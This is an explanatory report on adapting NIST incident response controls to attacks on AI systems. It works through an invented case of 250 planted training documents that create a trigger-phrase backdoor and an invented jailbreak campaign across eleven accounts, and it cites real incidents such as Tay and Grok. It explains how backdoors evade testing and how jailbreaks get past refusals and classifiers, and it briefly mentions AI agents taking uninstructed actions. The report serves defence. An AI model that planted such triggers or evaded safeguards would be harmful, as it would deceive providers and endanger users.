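# Detecting, analysing, prioritising and documenting attacks on AI systems: NIST incident handling applied to poisoned training data and jailbreak campaigns

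## The incident handling process and the two attacks examined

Incident handling is the work an organisation does between the first sign that someone may have attacked its systems and the return to normal operation. Staff notice something odd, find out what it is, decide how quickly it needs attention, limit the damage, repair what the attacker changed, and keep a record throughout. In the United States, the reference texts for this work come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies. Private organisations can choose to follow them.

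The examples in these texts are mostly attacks on computers, accounts and networks, such as ransomware, stolen credentials and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. An attacker can target an AI model without breaking into anything, by planting text in the data a company trains it on or by writing prompts that get a hosted model to produce material its provider prohibits. These attacks are model-level compromises, because they affect what a model has learned or what a user can get it to output. A conventional intrusion gains unauthorised access to computers, accounts or networks. Judging whether model-level compromises are harder to detect and to rate for severity first requires knowing how the process works on an ordinary target.

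### What IR-4 and IR-5 require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls, or safeguards for protecting an organisation's systems. Control IR-4 in Revision 5, titled "Incident Handling", has four clauses. The first requires an organisation to have an incident handling capability that includes "preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, and recovery". The organisation must also coordinate this work with its contingency planning (the plans for keeping operations going when a system fails) and use lessons from past incidents to improve procedures, training and testing. Finally, it must make the rigour and results of incident handling "comparable and predictable across the organization". This last requirement is harder to meet when one team rates break-ins to servers and another team, with different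 skills, rates misbehaving models.

The wording has been stable. FedRAMP's *Incident Response*, a page from the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, repeats the opening clause from release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, last modified in May 2026.

The four steps in this report's title differ from the list in IR-4, which treats detection and analysis as a single item and does not mention prioritisation in any of its four clauses. Documentation belongs to a separate control, IR-5, whose entire requirement is "Track and document incidents." NIST explains that this means keeping records of each incident and its status, along with the information needed for forensics (reconstructing events from the traces they leave) and for studying trends.

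IR-4 also has fifteen enhancements for organisations that need more than the base control. A few of them bear directly on detection and analysis. One covers information correlation, because some attacks become visible only when staff combine reports from different sources. Another covers the analysis of anomalous behaviour, including changes in usage patterns, and a third covers coordination with suppliers when an incident involves the supply chain. NIST's examples of suspected supply chain incidents include the insertion of counterfeit hardware or malicious code, but not of training text.

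### Where the four steps come from

The four-step list condenses the detection and analysis phase of an older guide, SP 800-61. *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), the second revision of that guide, divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Its stated primary focus is "detecting, analyzing, prioritizing, and handling incidents". Section 3.2, on detection and analysis, covers the signs of an incident, then analysis, documentation, prioritisation and whom to notify.

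Detection in this scheme starts with precursors and indicators. A precursor is a sign that an incident may later happen, such as a public threat from a hostile group. An indicator is a sign that an incident may have occurred or be under way. Cichonski and colleagues observe that most attacks have no precursors that the target could detect, so in practice detection begins with indicators, which are plentiful and often wrong.

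During analysis, a handler sorts these signs by asking whether each indicator is accurate and then whether it has an innocent cause, since a server can crash or an important file can change through human error. Until someone has made that judgement, a harmful occurrence is only an adverse event. Under the definition NIST takes from federal law, an event is an incident only if it jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or violates law or policy. Once the team believes it has an incident, it makes a quick first estimate of which systems are affected, who or what caused the incident and how, in just enough detail to decide what to do next.

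The team then prioritises incidents, because no team has the staff to handle them all at once. Cichonski and colleagues advise ranking incidents by their effect on the organisation's services, their effect on its information, and the effort recovery will take, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision, replaced this guide. It reorganised the guidance around the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which groups security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Its conversion table places the old detection and analysis phase mainly under Detect, but the new guide covers prioritising and record-keeping, both parts of that phase, under Respond.

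| Step | Section in Cichonski and colleagues | Category in Nelson and colleagues | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3.2.2 and 3.2.3, signs of an incident and their sources | DE.CM, continuous monitoring | Watch networks, software, data, personnel and outside providers for possible adverse events |
| Analyse | 3.2.4, incident analysis | DE.AE, adverse event analysis; RS.AN, incident analysis | Decide whether events amount to an incident; after that, establish the sequence, cause and magnitude |
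| Prioritise | 3.2.6, incident prioritisation | RS.MA, incident management | Validate reports, estimate severity and urgency, assign resources |
| Document | 3.2.5, incident documentation | RS.AN-06 and RS.AN-07, with status tracking under RS.MA | Record actions, preserve data and protect the records |

The 2025 guide splits analysis into two parts. Under DE.AE, staff study adverse events and declare an incident when the events meet the organisation's criteria. Under RS.AN, they investigate the declared incident. A team can finish the first part and spend weeks on the second. For example, it may be certain that an outsider used an employee's account but still not know what the outsider copied.

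The third revision deliberately leaves out instructions for handling incidents. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response "change so often and vary so much across technologies, environments, and organizations" that a single static publication can no longer keep up with them. They instead refer readers to online resources that NIST can update. NIST had begun to drop specifics earlier. Its 2008 summary of the first revision still listed the handling of specific types of incidents among the guide's topics (NIST, 2008). By 2012, Cichonski and colleagues thought it infeasible to write step-by-step instructions for every incident, and they excluded advice on particular attack routes but kept much of the general how-to material.

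The current guide gives no detailed procedures for either stolen passwords or poisoned datasets, so the lack of a procedure for attacks on models does not show that NIST considers them a special problem or no problem at all. Because it omits this detail, the superseded 2012 text remains the fuller description of what handlers do hour by hour.

Some of that description is out of date. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and that response and recovery usually took a day or two. They say recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they want organisations to share lessons as they find them instead of waiting for a meeting at the end.

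Documentation is the last of the four steps listed, but it begins at or near the start. Cichonski and colleagues tell a team that suspects an incident to begin recording facts immediately, timestamp every step, and keep opinions out of the log. Their checklist sets a slightly higher threshold, that the handler "believes" an incident has occurred, but the main text and closing recommendations say suspicion is enough. The team therefore keeps the log throughout analysis and prioritisation, recording every step it takes, including those that produce nothing useful.

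### An ordinary intrusion

The theft of an administrator's password illustrates the incident handling process, and Cichonski and colleagues include a similar case among their practice scenarios. On a Saturday night, intrusion detection software records a connection from an address on a watchlist to the organisation's VPN server, which staff use to reach the internal network from home. That alert is the detection step. The analyst opens a log, notes the time and calls the incident response team, which compares the intrusion detection, firewall and VPN records and finds the user ID behind the session. In this example, the ID belongs to a system administrator, who tells a handler by telephone that she has not logged on all day. The team now knows that it has an incident, and further records show that the intruder has opened two servers, one of which holds payroll files. The team puts this case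 ahead of all its other work because an administrator's account reaches almost everything and the intruder is still connected. Recovery looks predictable: disable the account, issue new credentials, rebuild the two servers, and clean the administrator's home computer, where a keystroke logger had captured the password. Every step goes into the log with a time and a name.

Several things made this easy. The login record showed who had logged in, when and from where. Whether the login was authorised had a definite answer, which one person could give by telephone. The team could count the servers the intruder had touched. Disabling the account closed that route in, although a careful team would also look for others.

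Many conventional intrusions are less straightforward than this. In another scenario from the same guide, a database administrator notices unfamiliar directory names, and the team finds that an attacker gained full control of the server six weeks earlier. Cichonski and colleagues write that, for many organisations, accurately detecting and assessing incidents is the most challenging part of the process, and that intrusion detection sensors may raise thousands or even millions of alerts a day. Nelson and colleagues also list estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of response. Comparing a difficult attack on a model with the Saturday-night password alone would not show that AI incidents are harder, so the comparison has to include the six-week intrusion as well.

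### How a model learns, and where an attacker can reach it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers, often billions, that training sets. The training data are the texts from which it learns. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a passage, compares the prediction with what the passage really contains, and adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error. For a single weight $w$ the basic adjustment is

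$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

where $g$ measures how steeply the error rises as $w$ rises, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training repeats this an enormous number of times over different passages.

Each document contributes small changes to a great many weights, and changes from other documents are added to them, so the finished weights contain no separate entry for any one document. This matters for incident handling because deleting a malicious document from a training dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it, whereas an administrator can remove a malicious file from a server by deleting it.

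Most companies fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a narrower set of texts, such as a firm's own support conversations. It changes the weights by the same mechanism as the original training. Because the dataset is smaller and closer to the model's eventual job, its contents can markedly affect how the model behaves in that job.

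Data poisoning exploits this stage, or the longer training before it. The attacker inserts or alters training data to make the resulting model behave as they want. Access to the company's computers would help, but the attacker can often manage without it by publishing text on public websites the company collects from, or by becoming a customer if the company accepts material from customers. Some poisoning aims to make a model generally worse or more biased. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise performs normally, and ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

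A jailbreak targets a model after training. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with serious crimes. These refusals are learned tendencies, so an input that differs enough from those the provider anticipated, called a jailbreak, can sometimes get past them. A jailbreak does not change the model's weights, so the next user's conversation starts from the same model as before, but the provider cannot take back the output the attacker obtained. A jailbreak campaign is a series of related attempts by one actor or group, often from many accounts.

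Since refusals can fail, many providers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that examines inputs or outputs and flags or blocks prohibited content. It typically scores each text and acts when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users, such as a novelist researching a crime scene. In NIST's vocabulary, a flag from the classifier is an indicator, like the watchlist alert in the password case. It gives someone a reason to investigate but does not establish what happened.

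### The two cases

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the dataset case, a company that sells accounting software fine-tunes an existing language model on 100,000 documents to build an assistant for its support page. Its staff scraped some of the documents from public user forums, and customers submitted the rest through a web form. An attacker planted 250 of the 100,000 documents, each pairing an unusual phrase with bad advice. The assistant passes its pre-release tests, none of which contains the phrase. Seven weeks after launch, a customer asks a routine question about invoices that happens to contain the phrase, and the assistant tells him to switch off an unrelated security setting. He sends the support desk a screenshot, but neither he nor the support desk has any reason to notice the phrase.

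At this point the company has only one screenshot. It does not know about the 250 documents, and an attack is not the most likely explanation. Language models can give wrong answers without an attacker, and a forum user may have recommended the same setting in good faith. The company has an adverse event but no record that would show who did what, as a VPN log would.

In the jailbreak case, a model provider offers a hosted model to account holders. Over ten days, its safeguard classifier flags prompts from eleven accounts. The prompts seek the same kind of prohibited output and share a framing that the analyst has not seen elsewhere. The model refuses most of them, but the analyst cannot immediately tell whether a handful of its answers contain anything the provider meant to prevent. Every account is valid, and nobody has stolen a password. One person or a group may control all eleven, or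 strangers may have copied the same prompt from a public forum. Some of the account holders could be researchers testing the safeguards.

The provider's analyst can follow the rule about early documentation fairly easily by opening a log when the similarity between the accounts starts to look like more than chance. The rule is harder for the software company to follow. Its support staff see wrong answers every week, and if they file the screenshot with the others, nobody suspects an attack or starts a log.

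## How IR-4 has been interpreted for AI systems

IR-4 does not mention AI, so an organisation has to work out what the control requires when an attack targets a model. NIST has started several documents that could help, but most of the practical detail so far comes from outside the agency.

### NIST's own drafts

NIST adapts its control catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system through overlays, which are selections of controls with changed wording or extra explanation. In August 2025 the agency released a concept paper for a series of overlays on AI. The bulletin announcing it, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, says that the guidelines will build on existing resources and frameworks, so NIST planned from the start to adapt the catalogue rather than write a new one.

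NIST (2026) published the first substantial text in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, such as one that estimates when a machine will fail. The outline works through eleven controls and enhancements as examples and lists 48 more as candidates. Neither group includes IR-4 or any other incident response control.

The omission of IR-4 does not mean that NIST has decided against it, since the agency describes the list as incomplete and asked readers to point out gaps. NIST also assumes that organisations using the overlay already have a cybersecurity programme and have implemented its moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems of moderate sensitivity. Such organisations would normally be able to handle incidents already. That explains only part of the omission, because five of the eleven worked examples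 are also in the moderate baseline, and NIST still added AI guidance to them. For example, its note on least privilege, the rule that users get only the access they need, extends the rule to training pipelines and AI agents. The outline has no equivalent note for incident handlers.

Two of the examples come close to incident handling. Under SI-04(02), on automated monitoring, tools should identify attempts to subvert a model, including by poisoning, and alert staff according to severity thresholds set by the organisation. Under SC-05(03), activity outside known performance limits "should result in notifications and incident response measures". NIST does not describe those measures or explain how a tool would recognise poisoning, which the accounting software company in the dataset case cannot do. Even when finished, this overlay would fit the two invented cases only loosely. The company's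 assistant generates text, so it belongs in a planned volume on generative AI, and the provider in the jailbreak case would need a separate one for AI developers.

NIST intended to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). As of 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists nothing later than the January outline. NIST renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS) after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not alter its earlier documents, including the January outline.

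A second project starts from the Cybersecurity Framework, the six-function scheme that the current SP 800-61 also uses. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has a table for each function, including Detect and Respond. Each table gives considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI, and proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome. Both invented cases fall under securing AI systems. The priorities help a company plan which capabilities to build first, but they do not help a handler decide which incident to take first. The project, now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, is still reviewing comments.

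NIST addressed incident handling more directly at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. They asked in their slides, without answering, whether the existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguished incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it deceives people or strengthens an attacker or defender. He also asked which example incidents would motivate new guidance. That is a reasonable test, since new guidance is worth writing only if the existing guidance handles some cases badly.

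NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, concludes that SP 800-61 needs updating. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with no deadline for either. The dataset case would belong in Part A. The jailbreak case could go in either part, because the attacker defeats a safeguard and can then misuse the prohibited output.

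Newer federal guidance addresses a different problem. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The practices build on the current SP 800-61. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they concern agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. The agencies count an action as instructed if an adversary caused it, for example through a planted backdoor. The dataset case therefore falls outside their central definition, and by the same reasoning so does a jailbroken answer.

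### Frameworks from MITRE and the Coalition for Secure AI

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, tried to connect SP 800-53 to AI before NIST's overlay project began. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) selects controls from the catalogue and links them to the threats in ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, because the same control can require different questions for each. In the dataset case, an assessor who examined only the environment and the platform would find nothing wrong, because the attack entered through the data and its effect is now in the model.

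SAFE-AI is mainly useful before an incident. NIST's Risk Management Framework is a seven-step cycle that federal agencies use to choose and check their controls. Kressel and colleagues add guidance to the Prepare, Select and Assess steps, and regard the other four, including Monitor, as largely unaffected. SAFE-AI can help an assessor check whether the software company is ready for a poisoned dataset, but it is much less help to a support agent who has just received a strange screenshot.

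One of their arguments does apply during an incident. They write that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains it and protect the model accordingly. They are concerned with leaks, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning, so the software company should treat any model trained on suspect documents as suspect.

The fullest of these frameworks for handling the incident itself is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS Open. It covers only what is specific to AI and refers readers to existing guides for everything else. It uses two versions of the NIST life cycle. An opening table follows the six functions of the current SP 800-61, while the detailed workflow follows the four phases of the 2012 guide. This is untidy, but handlers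 trained on the older guide will recognise the phases.

| Phase | Some of what CoSAI adds for AI | How it could apply in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Inventories of datasets and models, logs of inputs and outputs, secure backups of models | The software company can return to the model it had before fine-tuning |
| Detection and analysis | Classifiers, checks for similar wording, monitoring of user feedback, human review | The screenshot counts as a signal; similar wording links the eleven accounts |
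| Containment, eradication and recovery | Prompt filters, blocks on users, removal of poisoned data, return to an earlier model, copies of weights before any change | The provider blocks accounts; the software company saves the suspect model before replacing it |
| Post-incident activity | Root cause analysis, changes to prompts and monitoring, submissions to ATLAS | Each organisation records the attack so that others can look for it |

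The applications in the last column are interpretation, since the framework covers AI systems in general. Monitoring user feedback would help the software company most. CoSAI advises setting clear thresholds for alerts but does not specify how many or what kind of wrong answers should start an investigation. The framework also contains a playbook for poisoned training data and a list of fields to log.

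CoSAI recommends using AI to help summarise evidence. However, in *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Deloitte consultants Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's safeguards may make it refuse to examine hostile prompts, such as the flagged prompts that the analyst in the jailbreak case might paste in. They suggest arranging access in advance to an alternative model that staff can run in isolation.

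CoSAI also divides duties between providers and consumers. Providers, which include the developers of base models and the companies that host them, are responsible for the model's robustness, safety training, standard guardrails and infrastructure. Consumers, the organisations that build applications on models or use them, must control prompts, filter content in their own applications, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

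This division works for a company that uses somebody else's model unchanged. But the software company fine-tuned the model, so it has taken on part of the provider's job. CoSAI elsewhere recommends validating training pipelines against poisoning, but its short division of duties does not assign that task to a company that fine-tunes a provider's model. The sensible reading is that whoever chooses the training data must be able to investigate it. In the jailbreak case, the consumers are the account holders, and some of them may be the attackers, so the provider cannot leave detection to them.

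### Four enhancements in the two cases

NIST wrote the IR-4 enhancements for information systems in general, so applying them to poisoned data or jailbreaks requires interpretation. Four of the enhancements would change what the two invented organisations do.

Information correlation could help the software company recognise that a wrong answer is part of a pattern. Suppose that over seven weeks the assistant advises three customers to switch off the same security setting, and each complains to a different support agent. Each agent sees an ordinary wrong answer. A colleague who reads all three complaints can see that the assistant keeps giving this advice in reply to unrelated questions, and could find the phrase they share by comparing them. This works only if the support desk stores the full question and the model version with every complaint, because a single screenshot gives the colleague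 nothing to compare. The model provider starts from a better position because one classifier already examines the prompts from all eleven accounts, and the analyst can compare its flags with the accounts' registration records.

Behaviour analysis suits the jailbreak case well. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a sudden rise in refusals followed by successful requests as a classic sign of a jailbreak in progress, and the provider can look for that sequence in each account. In the dataset case, the attacker had finished before training began and may never use the assistant. The software company can still examine old records from its web form, which may show that one customer submitted an unusual number of documents in an afternoon. Beyond those records, it can study only the model's own behaviour. That would mean applying the enhancement more broadly than usual, since it normally concerns what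 an adversary does.

For supply chain coordination, the obvious supplier for the software company to contact is the developer of the model it fine-tuned. The fault may predate the fine-tuning, so the company should put the customer's question to the original model and ask the developer whether others have reported the same advice. Coordinating with the forums and customers that supplied the training text is harder. They are part of the supply chain in practice, but the company may have no contract that would oblige a forum to say who posted a message. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities. Such terms would help with the model's developer, but not with a public forum.

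For the model provider, the relevant part of the supply chain is downstream, among its customers. One of the eleven accounts may belong to a firm that built a product on the hosted model, in which case the firm's users wrote the prompts. If the provider sees only the firm's account, it needs the firm's help to identify those users.

The integrated response team is a group of specialists that an organisation can deploy to any location within a set time. When the target is a hosted model, the team's mix of skills matters much more than its ability to travel. The software company needs someone who can trace a document through the fine-tuning process and compare two versions of a model. CoSAI's recommended team would cover this because it includes machine learning engineers and data scientists alongside security, legal, business and communications staff. It does not explicitly include an expert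 in the subject of the prohibited output. The model provider needs one to judge whether its handful of doubtful answers contain anything dangerous. If the answers concern chemistry, for example, a security analyst may be unable to tell a working method from a plausible mistake.

### Whether the existing process can be extended

All of this guidance adapts the existing process. The main objection is that the process relies on assumptions that hold for ordinary software but not for models. Meghnagi and colleagues list three: that a system is deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), that a patch can remove a vulnerability, and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs and disk images.

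Comparing repairs is the easiest way to understand the objection. Suppose a web server reveals a private file when it receives a particular request. An engineer sends that request to a copy of the server, gets the same file, and traces the fault to a line of code that failed to check the request. The engineer corrects the line and sends the request again, and the server refuses it. This confirms that the repair works for that request, and reading the corrected line gives good reason to expect that it works for similar ones.

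Each step of this repair works somewhat differently for a language model. The same prompt may produce a prohibited answer in one session and a refusal in the next, so one failed attempt to reproduce the answer proves little. The behaviour comes from the weights acting together, so there is no single faulty line to find. If the provider trains its model to refuse the framing that the eleven accounts used, a reworded version may still succeed. Meghnagi and colleagues add that such changes can alter a system's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. The provider can make the attack less likely to work, but it cannot easily confirm that the weakness is gone.

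NIST writes in IR 8621, as quoted by MeriTalk, that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

IR-4 requires none of these assumptions. Its clauses don't mention a patch or a reproducible fault, and handlers already deal with incidents that have neither. In the Saturday-night password theft, the VPN server worked as designed and accepted a valid password. No patch would have prevented the login, and the team could not prove that the administrator would never pick up another keystroke logger.

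A separate process for AI would also cause problems when one incident includes both a conventional intrusion and a poisoned model. For example, an attacker could plant the 250 documents by breaking into the software company's data store. Two teams would then follow different procedures for the same incident, which would make it harder to produce the comparable results that IR-4 requires. This is a strong reason to keep a single process.

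Even those who say the assumptions fail do not propose discarding the process. Meghnagi and colleagues say incident response programmes need not be rebuilt from scratch, and set out a ninety-day plan for adding new incident categories, logs and playbooks. They work for a firm that sells advice to companies, so their plan warrants some caution, but NIST took a similar position when it chose to update SP 800-61. Kressel and colleagues likewise expect security assessment to remain largely the same, with changes only to the controls that AI affects. The practical disagreement is over how much of the content must be new.

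Detecting attacks on AI systems mainly requires new records. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records only a normal request and a successful response. To see more, an organisation has to log prompts and outputs. This is a substantial change, but the need for it does not arise from the lack of a reproducible fault, and an organisation can make it within the existing incident handling process.

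Eradication and recovery are harder to adapt because the team has to decide when it has finished. CoSAI's checks after a repair include trying to reproduce the attack, but CoSAI also warns that a model will generally not give exactly the same output twice. The team can account for this variation by repeating each attempt many times and measuring how often it succeeds. It can also reduce some of the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. CoSAI lists this as a containment measure, but an investigator with access to the model could also do it during testing.

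Meghnagi and colleagues recommend regression testing in place of the proof that a patch provides. This means rerunning a fixed set of hostile and ordinary prompts after every change. The model provider could add the eleven accounts' prompts to that set and would at least learn whether the known attack still works. The software company could not run an equivalent test until it had found the trigger phrase.

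## When an attack on a model counts as an incident

A team that uses one process for servers and models must still decide when to start it. Under entry DE.AE-08 of the current SP 800-61 (Nelson et al.), staff declare an incident once adverse events meet the organisation's own criteria. SP 800-61 uses the federal definition of an incident, which covers both poisoned data and jailbreaks, but for different reasons.

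### The legal definition

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which sets security duties for federal agencies, defines an incident as an occurrence that meets either of two tests. The definition is now in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. An occurrence meets the jeopardy test if, "without lawful authority", it endangers or is about to endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It meets the violation test if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use policies.

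Under the same statute, integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction" and includes authenticity. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

The 2012 guide had only a version of the violation test. That version is hard to apply to a forum user who has never agreed to a company's policies, so the jeopardy test matters a good deal for poisoned data. Private companies need not use the federal definition unless a contract requires it. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's contracting rules repeat both tests in *3004.470-2 Definitions*.

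### Applying the jeopardy test to the dataset case

The 250 planted documents meet the jeopardy test if they affect information or an information system, endanger its integrity, and do so without lawful authority. The dataset is information and the support assistant is an information system, so nobody is likely to dispute the first condition.

It takes more argument to show that the attack compromised integrity, because the attacker did not alter any file the software company had already stored. Staff copied the forum posts as they found them, and the web form saved what customers typed. The company therefore has an accurate copy of what it collected, and one could argue that nobody modified it improperly.

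That argument works fairly well for the files but fails for the assistant, which now gives advice the attacker chose. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) classes an attack as an integrity violation if it makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. The files' authenticity is also in question, because the attacker passed off the planted documents as genuine support advice.

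The condition about lawful authority is the hardest to apply. Anyone may post on a public forum, but that permission does not extend to tampering with a company's software, even though the company chose to copy the posts. Cichonski and colleagues count it as an incident when users open an emailed "quarterly report" that is really malware, although sending email is lawful and the recipients chose to open the file. The same reasoning applies when an attacker buys a web domain listed in a training dataset and replaces the site's content, a method NIST describes.

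The comparison with email does not hold when the author of a post meant no harm. If a forum user sincerely recommended switching off the security setting and never thought about AI training, the company would have collected bad advice, but nobody would have tampered with anything. A planted document could contain exactly the same words, so the company has to look at evidence beyond the text of one document, such as whether many documents from supposedly unrelated people contain the same unusual phrase.

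The company could avoid some of this difficulty by prohibiting deliberately false submissions in the terms of its web form, so that a planted document also meets the violation test. The company could also adopt a broader definition of an incident, such as the one in *Security incidents*, a handbook page by 18F, a former US government technology team. That definition covers anything that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" a system or its information and does not mention lawful authority. The company would then no longer have to prove tampering before declaring an incident, but many honest mistakes would also count as incidents.

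### Applying the violation test to the jailbreak case

In the jailbreak case, all eleven account holders have permission to send prompts, and they send them through the provider's interface. Their prompts do not change the model's weights or stop other customers from using the service, and the prohibited output would not normally contain the provider's secrets. On the usual reading, the campaign therefore does not meet the jeopardy test.

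NIST's taxonomy suggests that the violation test fits jailbreaks more naturally, because it lists "misuse enablement" as a separate attacker goal from integrity violation. Misuse enablement means deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. There is still a case for treating a jailbreak as an integrity violation, since a jailbroken model works against its provider's objectives, which resembles NIST's description of that category. The taxonomy does not settle the legal question, because NIST wrote it to classify attacks and not to interpret FISMA.

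Cichonski and colleagues include a category called "Improper Usage" for incidents in which an authorised user violates an acceptable-use policy. Whether a jailbreak fits depends on what the policy prohibits. If it bans only certain harmful content, a user who tricks the model into writing a rude poem may not have violated it. If it bans any attempt to bypass the safeguards, a jailbreak prompt is a violation even when the model refuses it. A provider can therefore greatly change its number of incidents by rewording its policy.

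Some prompt attacks meet the jeopardy test. NIST notes that a user may extract private information that the developer gave the model, which is a loss of confidentiality. If the model can operate other software, a user may also get it to run harmful commands on a database. Poisoning can also produce a jailbreak, since an attacker can plant a phrase in the training data that later unlocks prohibited output. A provider that found such a phrase would need to investigate both its training data and the accounts that used the phrase.

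### Vulnerabilities, attempts and misuse

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, such as the model's tendency to comply with requests that use the framing from the jailbreak case. It exists even if nobody has exploited it, so it is not an incident on its own. If a user sends a prompt with that framing and the model refuses, the prompt is an attempt. The jailbreak succeeds only when the model produces output that the safeguards should have prevented.

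A jailbreak campaign can be an incident even if every attempt fails. If eleven accounts try variations of the same framing, the provider has evidence of sustained effort, which a single refused prompt would not give.

People can also misuse a model that works as its designers intended. A fraudster might ask it for a polite payment reminder and send that to people who owe nothing. The request contains no grounds for refusal, and the fraudster has not bypassed any safeguard. This probably violates the provider's acceptable-use policy, so it can be an incident under the violation test. But there is no jailbreak to fix, and the fraud team may be better placed than the security team to deal with it.

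Accidental data errors are usually adverse events rather than incidents. If an employee of the software company loads an old manual into the dataset by mistake, the assistant may give wrong answers, but nobody has attacked it. Carelessness can still cause an incident when it breaks a security procedure or exposes protected information.

CoSAI uses "incident" more broadly than federal law does. Its list includes algorithmic bias and model drift, which is a loss of accuracy as the data a model receives in use changes. A company may want one team to handle all these problems, but it should record which ones meet the security definition. Otherwise its count of security incidents will include models that have only gone out of date.

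### Testing the distinctions

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a difficult early example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and took it down after less than 24 hours because it had begun to post offensive messages. NIST gives it as the first example of a real-world poisoning attack, although public evidence about the cause is limited. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it learned the phrases it repeated.

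If Tay only repeated the phrases, users were misusing a feature that worked as designed, which would have been an incident only if they broke a law or a policy. If Tay also learned the phrases, users had changed how it would answer other people, which endangered its integrity. A response team could have acted before finding out which had happened. Under DE.AE-08, staff apply their criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so they can declare an incident on a reasonable assumption and correct the record later.

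In May 2025, someone attacked xAI's chatbot Grok by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users' messages. Grok then began to raise South African racial politics in replies to unrelated questions. The attack did not involve training data or a jailbreak. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said it had circumvented the company's code review process for prompts.

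Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee made the change. If that employee had permission to edit prompts, it is debatable whether they lacked lawful authority, and therefore whether the change meets the jeopardy test. It more clearly meets the violation test, if xAI's review process counts as a security procedure. The company also said the change violated its "core values", but an offensive answer alone would not count as an incident under FISMA.

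Almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI, which did not explain how the change got past review. VentureBeat reported that Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited a file. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also attributed an incident in February to an unauthorised prompt change. A company that has reported two such changes has good reason to treat every unreviewed change to a live prompt as an incident, regardless of the model's later output.

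A published jailbreak technique that nobody has used is normally a precursor. Cichonski and colleagues use that term for the announcement of a new exploit that would work against an organisation's mail server. The provider should test the technique and, if it works, record a vulnerability. An "imminent threat" requires a factual basis for believing that a specific incident is about to occur. Posts by users planning to try the technique on the provider's model that evening would probably be enough. A precursor may quickly become an imminent threat, since anyone with an account can copy a published prompt.

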